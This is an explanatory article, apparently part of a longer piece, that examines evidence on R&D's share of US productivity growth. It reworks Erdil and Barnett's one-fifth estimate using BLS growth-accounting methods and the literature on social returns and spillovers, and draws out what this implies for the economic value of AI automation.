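# Evidence that research and development drives only a small share of economic growth

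## The claim and the terms it uses

Research and development (R&D) is the organised search for new knowledge, products and processes. Economists broadly agree that living standards in rich countries could not have risen as they did over the past two centuries without new technology. They agree much less about how much of that rise came from R&D rather than from investment in machines and buildings, better schooling, better management and the small improvements people find while doing their jobs. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI may come to do research. Automating research could be the most valuable thing AI does if research drives most growth, but most of AI's value probably lies elsewhere if research drives only a small part.

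In March 2025 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, published *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who were then researchers there. They attributed about a fifth of recent growth in US labour productivity to R&D. They concluded that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work across the whole economy, which they call broad automation.

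### Growth accounting in a small example

If an economy's output grows by 3 percent in a year while hours worked grow by 1 percent, labour productivity (output per hour) grows by about 2 percent. Growth accounting is the standard method for dividing those 2 percentage points among their sources.

Part of the gain comes from equipment. Say the economy's capital (its machines, buildings and software) grew by 3.5 percent, so that capital per hour worked grew by 2.5 percent. Economists call this capital deepening. To know how much extra output it explains, one needs an elasticity: the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.4 for capital, the sum is:

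growth in output per hour = (elasticity of capital × growth in capital per hour) + TFP growth

2.0 = (0.4 × 2.5) + 1.0

Capital deepening explains one point. The other is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth left after subtracting the growth of measured labour and capital.

Growth accountants don't observe the 0.4 directly, so they usually take it from income shares. If 40 percent of national income goes to the owners of capital and 60 percent to workers, they set the elasticities at 0.4 and 0.6. They reason that firms in competitive markets keep adding an input until the last unit brings in only what it costs, so the payments to an input reflect what it adds to output.

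TFP is a residual, so it includes the effects of new technology but also of better management, the movement of workers from bad firms to good ones, learning by doing (productivity gains that come from the experience of producing), and measurement error. To isolate the part due to research, economists start from formal R&D, which is research and development as official statistics define and count it. They add up past spending, allowing for delay and for knowledge losing its value, and call the result the R&D stock. If this stock grows by 4 percent a year in the example, and output has an elasticity of 0.05 with respect to it, R&D contributes 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. That is a fifth of TFP growth but only a tenth of labour productivity growth, and switching between the two denominators causes a good deal of confusion.

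The income-share method works badly for research because of spillovers, which are benefits that go to people other than those who paid for the research. If a bakery hires an engineer to design a better oven and its rivals copy the design, the rivals' gains don't appear in the first bakery's income. Economists therefore have to get the elasticity for R&D from another source, and much of the dispute over the historical record is about which source to use.

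### How Erdil and Barnett reach one fifth

Erdil and Barnett assume that R&D affects the economy mainly by raising productivity, which would make its share of past productivity growth a reasonable measure of its value. Their main figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity grew by around 1.9 percent a year and TFP by around 0.8 percent. The Bureau attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that TFP growth to R&D financed by private firms, which it calculates from the growth of the R&D stock and an estimated return on that stock.

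Publicly funded research needs a separate estimate. It makes up only about a quarter of US R&D spending, but one might expect larger spillovers from it, since governments pay for a lot of basic science that anyone can use. Erdil and Barnett rely here on a 2023 paper by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who attribute about a quarter of TFP growth to public R&D. A quarter of 0.8 is again 0.2. (This implies that a public research dollar does about three times as much for growth as a private one, since the public budget is a third the size of the private one.)

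The resulting sum, with the figures from Epoch AI rounded as in the essay, looks like this:

| Component | Points of growth a year | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.9 | 100% |
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | about half |
| TFP | 0.8 | about 40% |
| – private R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| – public R&D | about 0.2 | about 10% |
| All R&D | about 0.4 | about 20% |

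Neither capital nor TFP explains the remaining 0.1 to 0.2 points, which official accounts usually attribute to a better educated and more experienced workforce. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the TFP growth that R&D doesn't explain to management, learning by doing and the spread of knowledge between firms.

On the same figures, R&D accounts for half of TFP growth. "A fifth" and "a half" are the same 0.4 points over different denominators, and which is more informative depends on whether capital deepening is a separate source of growth. Someone who thinks firms buy new machines largely because research has made them worth buying would credit research with some of the growth from those machines. The 0.4 is also the sum of two estimates of 0.2 made by different methods, and an error in either would change the total substantially. If the true private figure were 0.4, R&D's share would be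 nearly a third instead of a fifth.

Erdil and Barnett check the private R&D part of the estimate against investment spending. Capital deepening accounts for about 50 percent of labour productivity growth and private R&D for about 10 percent. If investors get similar returns from both, they should spend about five times as much on capital as on research. US spending fits this ratio, at around $5 trillion a year on capital investment and around $1 trillion on private R&D. The essay states that the check assumes that the other drivers of TFP are hard to invest in directly and that returns to capital and research diminish equally steeply.

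The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm sets its research budget according to what it will earn, and spillovers are the benefits that go to others. A spending ratio of one to five is what one would see if research had few spillovers, but one might also see it if the spillovers were enormous. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge this, calling it "not a priori implausible" that the data understate R&D, either because of large spillovers or because researchers duplicate one another's work, which would hold spending down. They reply that TFP varies across countries and periods for so many other reasons that R&D is unlikely to explain most of it.

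### From past growth to the value of AI

Erdil and Barnett use elasticities to extend the historical claim to AI. The elasticity of US output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so a one percent increase in all labour would add about 0.6 percent to output. They think this elasticity is probably around five times the one for R&D. That would put the R&D elasticity near 0.12, so a one percent increase in research effort would add about 0.12 percent. They also note that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in explicit R&D. Their rule of thumb is that automating whatever the economy pays most for creates the most value.

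If research has a fifth of labour's effect on output (the ratio of five) for a twentieth of the pay (the ratio of twenty), then a dollar of research pay has about four times the effect of a dollar of ordinary pay. Part of that gap reflects the laboratories and equipment that researchers use, but spillovers would produce the same pattern. Automating one researcher may well be worth more than automating one accountant, but the essay's claim is about totals, and far more people do other kinds of work.

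Erdil and Barnett also test their argument under an assumption they call unsupported, that research is the sole source of TFP growth. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made this assumption in an influential 2020 paper, and Erdil and Barnett note that the paper's estimates imply an elasticity for R&D spending of about 0.3. That would make research about as important as capital and half as important as labour. For comparing inputs, this is perhaps their most robust point, because it does not depend on the one-fifth figure.

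Automating labour would also make growth accelerate, rather than raise output only once. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) had already set out the mechanism in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. It depends on increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Today an economy can reinvest its output in more machines but cannot manufacture more workers, so labour holds growth back. AI systems that do the work of people remove that limit, since the economy can build them like any other capital. The economy can then use its output to add workers as well as machines, it learns more from producing as it gets larger, and growth accelerates. Although Erdil and Barnett are sceptical about the importance of research, they suggest in the 2025 essay that AI might raise growth to ten times its present rate or more.

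The essay contains two further arguments against the objection that AI will break with the historical pattern. One is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers, so automated researchers would soon run short of computing power. The other is that a researcher's job takes such a wide range of abilities that AI will master many ordinary jobs first.

### Two claims about automated research

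Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate R&D entirely, and used for nothing else, would be highly valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. They think this is hard to dispute. But they deny that automating R&D would be the most valuable use of such a technology in the real world, either before or after AI surpasses people at all relevant tasks.

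The two positions are compatible because a small elasticity can still produce a large effect when the input grows enormously. If the elasticity stayed at 0.12 while AI raised research effort a hundredfold, output would end up about 74 percent higher, which over ten years comes to between 5 and 6 percent of extra growth a year. A hundredfold increase in ordinary labour, with an elasticity of 0.6, would multiply output by almost sixteen, so a person can expect a great deal from automated research and still rank it second. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because elasticities estimated from modest changes are a poor guide to gigantic ones, and shortages of other inputs would lower both results.

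The essay's use of "valuable" is somewhat ambiguous between revenue for companies and benefit to society. It argues in part that companies do not capture most of the benefits of their R&D, so AI developers will have more reason to sell systems that do other work. In a recorded conversation about their forecasts, Erdil raised the objection that researchers create huge benefits that nobody pays them for, and said he did not find it very plausible. Barnett added that even if it were true, a company such as Anthropic would not devote most of its computing power to biological research, because it would not collect the proceeds. This is a good reason to expect firms to use AI mainly for ordinary work, but it does not show that ordinary work is more valuable to society. If spillovers are large enough, R&D could be the more valuable use for society even if ordinary work earns firms more.

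### Technological progress without formal R&D

Replying later to critics of the essay, Barnett addressed a different misreading. He wrote that his claim that R&D is less valuable than broad automation does not imply that technological progress is less important than other sources of value. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the labour of people not counted as researchers, such as those who build instruments, run plants and get new methods working outside the laboratory. His test for the thesis is to increase one input at a time and compare the effects on output. He predicts that automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly.

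The historical claim is about what produces technological progress, and it is compatible with such progress accounting for most of the difference between the present and the past. In an interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that the big difference between today's world and that of 1750 is technology, which surely comes from R&D. Erdil answered that it also took a long build-up of capital, and Besiroglu that invention and building go on together. Nobody twenty years earlier had a design for the solar panel of 2025, which emerged over many rounds of new ideas, production and cheaper materials. Erdil's other example was the light bulb. The basic idea was simple, but Edison had to test a great many filaments to find one that lasted, and then had to build power stations and lines because American homes had no electricity.

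In the same interview, Besiroglu compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power did increase dramatically, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed dramatically, and Besiroglu doubts that power was the central part of the story. He expects the same of AI, with very capable systems being one of many important changes. Erdil complained that people sometimes think the two of them consider R&D unimportant. They think it is necessary but less important than some other inputs, none of which could sustain growth on its own.

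Patel asked where R&D ends. He would call it R&D if AIs replaced the process engineers at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and found ways to raise its yields. Erdil and Besiroglu did not fully settle the question and turned to the need to scale everything at once. Official statisticians have to draw a line somewhere between research and the ordinary improvement of production, and the more they count as research, the larger the share of growth it explains. The figure of one-fifth covers only formal R&D, not all deliberate problem-solving, and an AI that was good at formal R&D would presumably be good at much of the other problem-solving too.

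By the time of the interview, the view was also the basis of a business. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a company that would make simulated workplaces and training data for teaching AI systems to do whole jobs. They were betting that the "lion's share of value from AI" would come from automating ordinary labour. The size of the market was part of the appeal, since employers pay around $18 trillion a year to US workers and around $60 trillion to workers worldwide. The founders therefore have a financial interest in the thesis, as does Patel, who disclosed an investment in the company. That interest is relevant to readers of the essay, which came out a few weeks before the announcement, although its figures can be judged on their merits.

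### The view they were answering, and what turns on it

Erdil and Barnett directed the essay at three heads of AI companies. The phrase they argue with most, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He used it to describe millions of imagined copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He guessed that more talented researchers could make the major discoveries of biology arrive ten or more times as fast. Erdil and Barnett also cite an interview in which Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spoke of curing all diseases and solving energy. Hassabis still held this view in February 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) to expect a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 or 15 years. The third text is *Three Observations*, in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,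 suggested that faster scientific progress might be AI's largest effect.

These texts support the charge only in part. Amodei chose topics that directly affect the quality of human life and expressly set aside others, including robotics and manufacturing, so his silence about broad automation is weak evidence that he discounts it. He also discusses at length what would hold back a country of geniuses, including slow experiments and missing data, and is less confident about economic growth than about invention. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow 20 percent a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Altman compares AI to the transistor, which ended up in almost every product, and imagines a million AI co-workers in every field of knowledge work. He wrote that AI's impact on science "may surpass everything else",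 but Erdil and Barnett report him as calling this likely. None of the three tried to divide future growth between research and other work. Erdil and Barnett are right that the popular view lacked an economic argument, though they had to assemble some of that view themselves.

Two months later, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) took a more explicit opposing position in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect an intelligence explosion first, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. A slower industrial explosion would follow, beginning with human workers directed by AI and moving on to robot factories that need no people. The two camps can agree that growth will become extremely fast, but they disagree about what happens before then, and where. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its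 output roughly every year.

In an Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett predict a transformation that is "diffuse and salient". Diffuse means that automation spreads beyond research jobs through a large part of the economy. Salient means that most people notice, for instance because many of them lose their jobs. Erdil and Barnett expect several such disruptive waves, over years or decades, before AI brings explosive growth or dramatic medical progress. Public opinion would shift long before the most powerful systems arrived, and they think policymakers would be mistaken to plan as though it will stay the same. They also advise AI companies to focus on systems that can do office work competently, and think it is more important to track progress on such ordinary skills than on research tasks.

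If the change starts inside a few companies' laboratories, most of this advice is wrong. Employment figures might look normal while AI systems improved their successors, and the companies' own staff would be best placed to notice. Governments would then need to know what was happening in those companies, and might have to act before most voters saw any reason to.

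## Official growth accounting of R&D

Half of the 0.4 points that Erdil and Barnett credit to R&D comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which has estimated the contribution of private research to productivity growth every year since 1989. BLS calculates this contribution from records of research spending and an assumed rate of return, rather than observing it directly. The estimate excludes what firms earn from their own research, which is counted elsewhere in the official accounts. Adding those earnings to Erdil and Barnett's total raises R&D's share of labour productivity growth from a fifth to a little over a quarter.

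### From research spending to points of growth

Sveikauskas (1986), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), set out the method in *The contribution of R&D to productivity growth*. He started with private firms' annual research spending, using National Science Foundation data, and adjusted it for inflation. Research has no market price of its own, so he used an index that gives about equal weight to pay and to the prices of what companies sell.

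BLS next adjusts for delay, adding applied research to the R&D stock two years after firms pay for it and basic research after five. Each year it also writes off 10 percent of the existing stock of applied research, but none of the basic research, which it assumes keeps its value indefinitely. The R&D stock is what remains from earlier years plus the newly added spending.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*, the stock grows from $2,677 billion to $2,748 billion in 2019, at 2012 prices. That is a net addition of $71 billion. BLS assumes a return of 30 percent, so each extra dollar in the stock raises output by 30 cents a year, and $71 billion raises it by about $21 billion. This was 0.15 percent of the output of private businesses outside farming, the sector that the series covers. The general formula is:

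contribution of R&D = rate of return × (net addition to the R&D stock ÷ previous year's output)

The average since 1987 is somewhat higher than the 2019 figure. With a net addition worth 0.7 percent of output, the sum is:

0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21 percentage points

This is the 0.2 that Erdil and Barnett use. The yearly figure ranges from 0.34 points in 2002 to 0.07 in 2012. Because of the two-year delay, these reflect applied research that firms paid for in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and in 2010, after the financial crisis.

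### The rate of return is an assumption

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does not use productivity growth to calculate R&D's contribution, so its figures would have been much the same if productivity had stagnated throughout the years covered. An earlier edition of its tables, *Contribution (1987-2016) and Stocks (1960-2016) of Research and Development (R&D)*, also lists actual TFP growth. TFP fell by 1.3 percent in 2008, when BLS credited R&D with 0.21 percentage points, and rose by 3.3 percent in 2010, when the R&D figure was 0.15.

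The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimate that private research contributes 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth assumes a 30 percent return to research, so it is not evidence that the return is modest. BLS chose 30 percent after reviewing many studies, whose estimates vary widely, and its calculation cannot test that choice. If the true return is 60 percent, the contribution is 0.4 points. The return would have to be around 130 percent for private research to explain all of the 0.9 points of annual TFP growth since 1987.

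In its *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explained that it had much less evidence on the return to public research. Because much government and university research has no commercial purpose, BLS might have assumed a return of 5 to 10 percent. However, a study of 16 rich countries by Dominique Guellec and Bruno van Pottelsberghe suggested that public research has about the same return as private research. BLS was unwilling to rely so heavily on a single study, so it raised its range only to 10 to 15 percent and used 10 percent.

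At that rate, public research added only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy between 1987 and 2016, according to BLS's *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018), even though the public R&D stock was larger than the private one throughout. At the 30 percent rate that BLS assumes for private research, the public contribution would have been about 0.15 points a year, closing most of the gap with the 0.2 that Erdil and Barnett take from Fieldhouse and Mertens.

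BLS also had to decide what to hold constant over time. It could have assumed a fixed elasticity of output with respect to the R&D stock. The two approaches are linked:

elasticity = rate of return × (R&D stock ÷ output)

The R&D stock tends to grow faster than output, so a fixed elasticity implies a falling return, and BLS considered that fall artificially steep. Its published figures imply that the private stock rose from about 13 percent of the sector's output in 1987 to about 19 percent in 2019. With a constant return of 30 percent, the elasticity therefore rose from 0.04 to nearly 0.06. Had BLS held the elasticity at 0.04, the return would have fallen to around 20 percent by 2019, and the contribution of R&D that year would have been a third smaller. An economist who thinks that ideas are getting harder to find might well prefer a fixed elasticity.

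### Lags matter little and depreciation matters a lot

In his 1986 article Sveikauskas estimated that R&D contributed between 0.1 and 0.2 points a year to productivity growth from 1948 to 1982, when TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year. His preferred figure was 0.14. He then changed his assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Points of growth a year, 1948–82 |
|---|---|
| Preferred version (two-year lag and 10% depreciation for applied research) | 0.14 |
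| One-year lag | 0.15 |
| Three-year lag | 0.14 |
| No depreciation | 0.33 |
| 20% depreciation | 0.09 |
| A fifth of federally funded research in industry included | 0.16 |
| Return falls from 30% to 20% between 1967 and 1982 | 0.13 |

A different lag hardly changes the result because research spending grows fairly smoothly from year to year. Depreciation matters because only net additions to the stock count towards growth, and some spending only replaces lost knowledge.

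Suppose the R&D stock grows by 7 percent a year, about its average pace in Sveikauskas's period. If it also depreciates by 10 percent a year, firms must spend 17 percent of its value each year, and 7/17 of that spending, or 41 percent, is a net addition to the stock. The net addition is all of the spending with no depreciation, and 7/27 of it, or 26 percent, with 20 percent depreciation. These fractions nearly reproduce the table, since 0.14 divided by 0.41 is 0.34.

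The R&D stock has grown more slowly since 1987, by about 4 percent a year, which makes the result even more sensitive to depreciation. By the same rough arithmetic, assuming no depreciation would raise the present 0.2 points to more than 0.6. That is probably too high, because a 30 percent return is a much bolder assumption for knowledge that lasts forever than for knowledge that fades. Anyone who lowers the depreciation rate should probably lower the return as well. Still, the choice of depreciation rate can more than double the estimate, and Sveikauskas conceded that economists knew little for certain about how fast R&D depreciates.

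Sveikauskas's finding that R&D contributed little to the productivity slowdown of the 1970s is more reliable. TFP grew by 1.7 percent a year up to 1973 and then fell by 0.2 percent a year until 1982, while the contribution of R&D fell only from 0.14 to 0.13 percentage points. Under all of his alternative assumptions, R&D accounted for less than a tenth of a point of the slowdown. His method is better suited to judging whether a change in research spending was large enough to matter than to measuring the total contribution of research. He cautioned, however, that his figures left out benefits to other industries, which take longer to appear.

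### Spillovers in one place, direct returns in another

Growth accountants calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, including researchers and their laboratories, from output growth. If a firm earns about as much from its research as the research cost, this subtraction also removes the firm's own gain. BLS concludes that any remaining effect of R&D on TFP must be a spillover.

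Another agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, accounts for the gain to the firm itself. Since 2013 it has treated R&D as an investment, so a research programme counts as an asset, as a factory does. BLS includes this asset in its measure of capital, and the return on it appears as part of capital deepening.

The two agencies need separate R&D stocks because knowledge can stop earning money for its owner long before it stops being useful. Sveikauskas (2007), in *R&D and Productivity Growth*, gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. One company brought the first statin to market in 1987 and showed that statins were safe and prevented deaths from heart disease. Another company later took over the market with a better statin. By then the first company's research had lost most of its value as an asset, but the whole industry still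 depended on it.

| | BLS spillover stock | BEA asset stock |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Value to other firms | Value to the owner |
| Whose research it includes | Privately financed only | Private, government, university and non-profit |
| Delay before research counts | Two years (applied), five years (basic) | Almost none |
| Annual depreciation | 10% for applied, none for basic (under 9% overall) | 15% or more |
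| Where the return appears | TFP | Capital deepening |

According to Sveikauskas, the depreciation rate chosen by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was enough on its own to make its R&D stock 44 percent larger in 2000 than it would have been at a 15 percent rate. On the web page for its series *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, BLS says that "both elements have to be included to understand the total impact of R&D". Erdil and Barnett included only one of these, the spillovers.

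The latest figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which BLS released in March. They cover private R&D only:

| Period | Labour productivity growth (%) | Direct return to R&D (points) | Spillovers from R&D (points) | Both as a share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 18% |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% |
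| 2024 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 1987–2024 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15% |

The shares are approximate because BLS rounds to one decimal place, so a published 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. The direct return was unusually high in 2024. The R&D that businesses hold as an asset grew by 6.3 percent that year, compared with an average of 4.7 percent since 1987, and accounted for about a quarter of all growth in capital.

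### Redoing the one-fifth sum

An index of R&D intensity in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series measures the direct return to R&D. It rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 100 in 2017 and 101.5 in 2024. If only the amount of R&D capital per hour worked had changed after 1987, output per hour would have been 4.8 percent higher by 2024, whereas it actually about doubled.

The index rises by about 0.11 percent a year up to 2017 and about 0.12 percent over the years that Erdil and Barnett studied. Single years are less informative. The biggest jump, more than half a percent in 2020, came largely from people working fewer hours in the pandemic, which raised R&D capital per hour without any extra research.

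With the direct return included, Erdil and Barnett's sum changes as follows:

| | Original sum (points) | With direct returns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Private R&D, spillovers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private R&D, direct return | left in capital deepening | 0.12 |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All R&D | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Share of labour productivity growth (1.9) | 21% | 27% |

The extra 0.12 points are subtracted from capital deepening, whose share of growth falls from about half to about 44 percent. This corrects the essay's arithmetic without overturning its conclusion, since nearly three quarters of growth still comes from something other than formal R&D. The conclusion is much more sensitive to the assumed return. Doubling the return to 60 percent, with the other figures unchanged, would raise R&D's contribution to 0.72 points, or 38 percent of growth.

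The figures cover slightly different parts of the economy. The spillover estimate and the intensity index cover private business outside farming, while the usual quarterly labour productivity statistics also include government enterprises such as the postal service. This makes little difference to the spillover contribution for 1987 to 2016, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculated as 0.21 and 0.20 on the two definitions. Adding farms makes just as little difference, since the R&D intensity index for the BLS's *Private Business Sector*, which includes them, also goes from 96.8 to 101.5. Private R&D's contribution is smaller for the whole economy, at only 0.14 points in the 2018 tables, because the same extra output is a smaller fraction of a total that includes government and non-profit bodies.

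Using the official 0.05 points for public research instead of Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate lowers the total to 0.37 points, again about a fifth of growth. The total may also count some gains twice. Sveikauskas argued in his 2007 review that government and university research mostly affects growth by giving companies something to develop, as when new findings about a disease lead drug makers to start research programmes. Growth accounting normally credits only the immediate source of a gain, so on this view, adding the university's research to the drug maker's treats research more generously than other inputs. The objection is fair as bookkeeping, but anyone who wants to know what would happen to growth without public research would still want to include it.

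To weight the different kinds of capital when estimating the direct return, BLS also assumes that all assets in an industry earn the same rate of return, after allowing for depreciation, taxes and changes in asset prices. Research is riskier than buildings, so firms may well require a higher return on it. If they earn one, the estimate of 0.12 points is too low.

The distinction between direct returns and spillovers also weakens Erdil and Barnett's check against investment spending, in which both ratios of capital to private R&D were about five to one. Their figure for R&D's contribution is the BLS estimate of spillovers, which firms have no reason to budget for. The check should use the direct return of 0.12 points. Other capital contributes about 0.83 points, so the ratio is nearly seven to one. That is not very different from five to one, but the essay's close match was partly luck.

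### Research that the official figures miss

When Sveikauskas introduced the estimate in 1986, he described it as the direct benefit to the industries that do research, not as a measure of spillovers. He expected the indirect benefit to other industries, such as banks that buy better computers, to be larger. His results by sector show how much the estimate leaves out. He tentatively attributed 0.41 points of annual productivity growth in manufacturing to R&D, but only 0.01 points in the rest of the economy, where firms did very little research of their own.

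The old and new descriptions are compatible if the 30 percent return covers everything an industry gains beyond the cost of its research. That return would then include spillovers to competitors who copy an invention, but not gains to customers in other industries.

Sveikauskas later gave a reason for caution about customers' gains. If statisticians miss improvements in computers, they understate the output of computer makers, and the banks that use them appear to become more productive for no visible reason. Better price data would raise both the measured output of the computer makers and the measured capital of the banks. These two corrections roughly cancel in economy-wide TFP, so he thinks that gains of this kind cannot explain TFP growth. Most of the gains would instead count as capital deepening, and growth accounting cannot settle whether to credit them to research or to investment.

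The BLS stock contains only research by US industry, so it also omits foreign research. In 1986 Sveikauskas left the influence of foreign research for later work, and in 2007 he noted that most studies of the returns to R&D still ignored effects across borders. When an American manufacturer becomes more productive by adopting a process from a German or Japanese laboratory, US TFP rises while the US R&D stock stays the same. Growth accountants cannot distinguish this gain from the effects of better management or learning by doing. Some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to the spread of knowledge between firms must therefore have begun as formal R&D in other countries. The share of US growth that depends on research done anywhere is higher than the share that depends on US research alone, by an amount these accounts do not measure, but the omission does not affect estimates of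 what US research spending adds to US growth.

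## Estimated returns to research

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes a 30 percent return on private research, and half of Erdil and Barnett's total depends on that assumption. Several other economists put the social return, which counts benefits to everyone, not only the funder, far above 30 percent. Their estimates would raise R&D's share of US labour productivity growth from a little over a quarter to about a third. The best-known argument that R&D contributes little to growth starts from how little firms spend on it.

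### What small research budgets imply

Comin (2004), in *R&D: A Small Contribution to Productivity Growth*, did an earlier and more rigorous version of Erdil and Barnett's check against investment spending. He estimated that R&D had contributed less than 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth since the Second World War. Productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year, so R&D explains at most 14 to 23 percent of that growth.

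Comin's argument relies on free entry. Anyone may start a research project, so firms keep starting them until the expected profits just cover the cost. Total research spending then equals the market value of the resulting inventions. The United States spent about 1.6 percent of GDP on non-defence research in this period, which Comin rounds up to 2 percent. A year's inventions were therefore worth no more than about 2 percent of GDP to their owners.

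The next step is to work out how many inventions that money bought. The more profit each invention earns, the more it is worth, and the fewer of them a given budget can represent. In a simple version of the model, this gives:

growth of research-based technology = (discount rate − output growth) ÷ [(profit share of sales × capital share ÷ R&D share) − 1]

In the 2003 draft of the paper, Comin uses a discount rate of 7 percent, output growth of 3.4 percent and a capital share of one third. Inventors charge 20 percent more than their costs, so a sixth of their sales revenue is profit:

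(0.07 − 0.034) ÷ [(1/6 × 1/3 ÷ 0.02) − 1] = 0.02

Research-based technology grows by 2 percent a year. Each 1 percent increase raises productivity by about 0.1 percent, so R&D contributes about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The upper bound of 0.3 to 0.5 points allows for delays before a product sells, new products that make whole groups of old ones obsolete, and imitators.

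One might think that this leaves out spillovers. Comin replies that an invention which is very useful to its buyers will also be in greater demand, so its inventor can charge more. On his formulas, if the markup is 50 percent instead of 20, each percent of technology growth adds 0.25 percent to productivity instead of 0.1. But the same research budget now represents technology growth of only 0.8 percent a year, and the contribution is still 0.2 points. As for benefits to later inventors, he argues that if today's research made tomorrow's much cheaper, firms would devote an ever larger share of income to it. A small and stable share suggests that they don't have that incentive. (Non-defence research did in fact rise as a share of GDP, but Comin calculates that allowing for this would lower his estimate.)

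The weak point in Comin's argument is the assumption that a firm can benefit from research only by buying the product that contains it. That is reasonable for a machine tool, but not for a published finding or a rival's design, which a firm can study for free. Comin acknowledges that a model without this assumption could attribute much more growth to R&D. He also applies the free-entry condition, under which profits just cover costs, to all non-defence research, although university research budgets are not set this way.

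Comin had good reason to look for an alternative to the statistical studies of the time, which put the social return to research at 70 to 100 percent, high enough for research to explain all TFP growth. Well-managed firms may be more productive and also do more research, without the research causing the higher productivity. Comin cites a 1998 paper by Charles Jones and John Williams, in which the effect of R&D almost disappears once the regressions allow for fixed differences of this kind. The Congressional Budget Office (2005), in *R&D and Productivity Growth*, found a similar pattern across the literature. Comparisons between firms and studies that followed productivity over time should in principle agree, but the comparisons gave strong results while the studies over time gave much smaller ones, often indistinguishable from zero.

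### Spillovers between firms

A later group of studies addresses both problems by measuring benefits that nobody pays for and by using changes in research that have an outside cause. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguishes two opposite effects of one firm's research on other firms. It helps firms that use similar technology, because they learn from it, and hurts firms that sell to the same customers, because they lose business. On an Epoch AI podcast, the economist Phil Trammell illustrated lost business with Amazon, where billions spent on perfecting logistics could make the founder very rich even if shoppers would have been almost as well off at Walmart. If most research were like this, firms would be doing too much of it.

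To separate the two effects, Bloom and colleagues measure how close each pair of firms is in technology, based on the kinds of patents they hold, and in the market, based on the industries they sell in. For example, a maker of medical scanners and a maker of cameras might patent similar sensors but share no customers. For each firm, the economists add up the R&D stocks of all other firms, weighted by closeness, and test whether the firm does better when that total rises.

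Bloom and colleagues found that the benefits of a firm's research to other firms clearly outweigh the business those firms lose to it, and that the social return is at least twice the private one. They used tax credits to isolate the effect of research, because a surge in demand for a technology could raise both research and productivity. When a state makes research cheaper, firms with inventors there do more of it, for reasons that have little to do with the prospects of similar firms elsewhere.

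*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extends the data to 2015 and to nearly 2,000 firms. It estimates that an additional dollar of research returns 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the firm. An earlier draft, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), reported that the ratio of the social return to the firm's return had risen from three to four.

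These figures cover only publicly listed companies that hold patents. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns for smaller firms, which tend to work in technological niches, so 58 percent may be too high for private research as a whole. It may also be too low, because regressions of this kind mostly miss benefits to distant fields and to research done much later, as Jones and Summers (2022) point out in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*.

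The gap between 14 and 58 percent shows how much spillovers can distort Erdil and Barnett's spending check. If capital earns the same private return as research but has no spillovers, and research does four times as much for society as for the firm, then spending five times as much on capital as on research makes capital's contribution to output only 1.25 times as large. Epoch AI's essay may be right to reply that too many other things affect TFP, but the match between spending and contributions no longer supports that reply.

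### Government research

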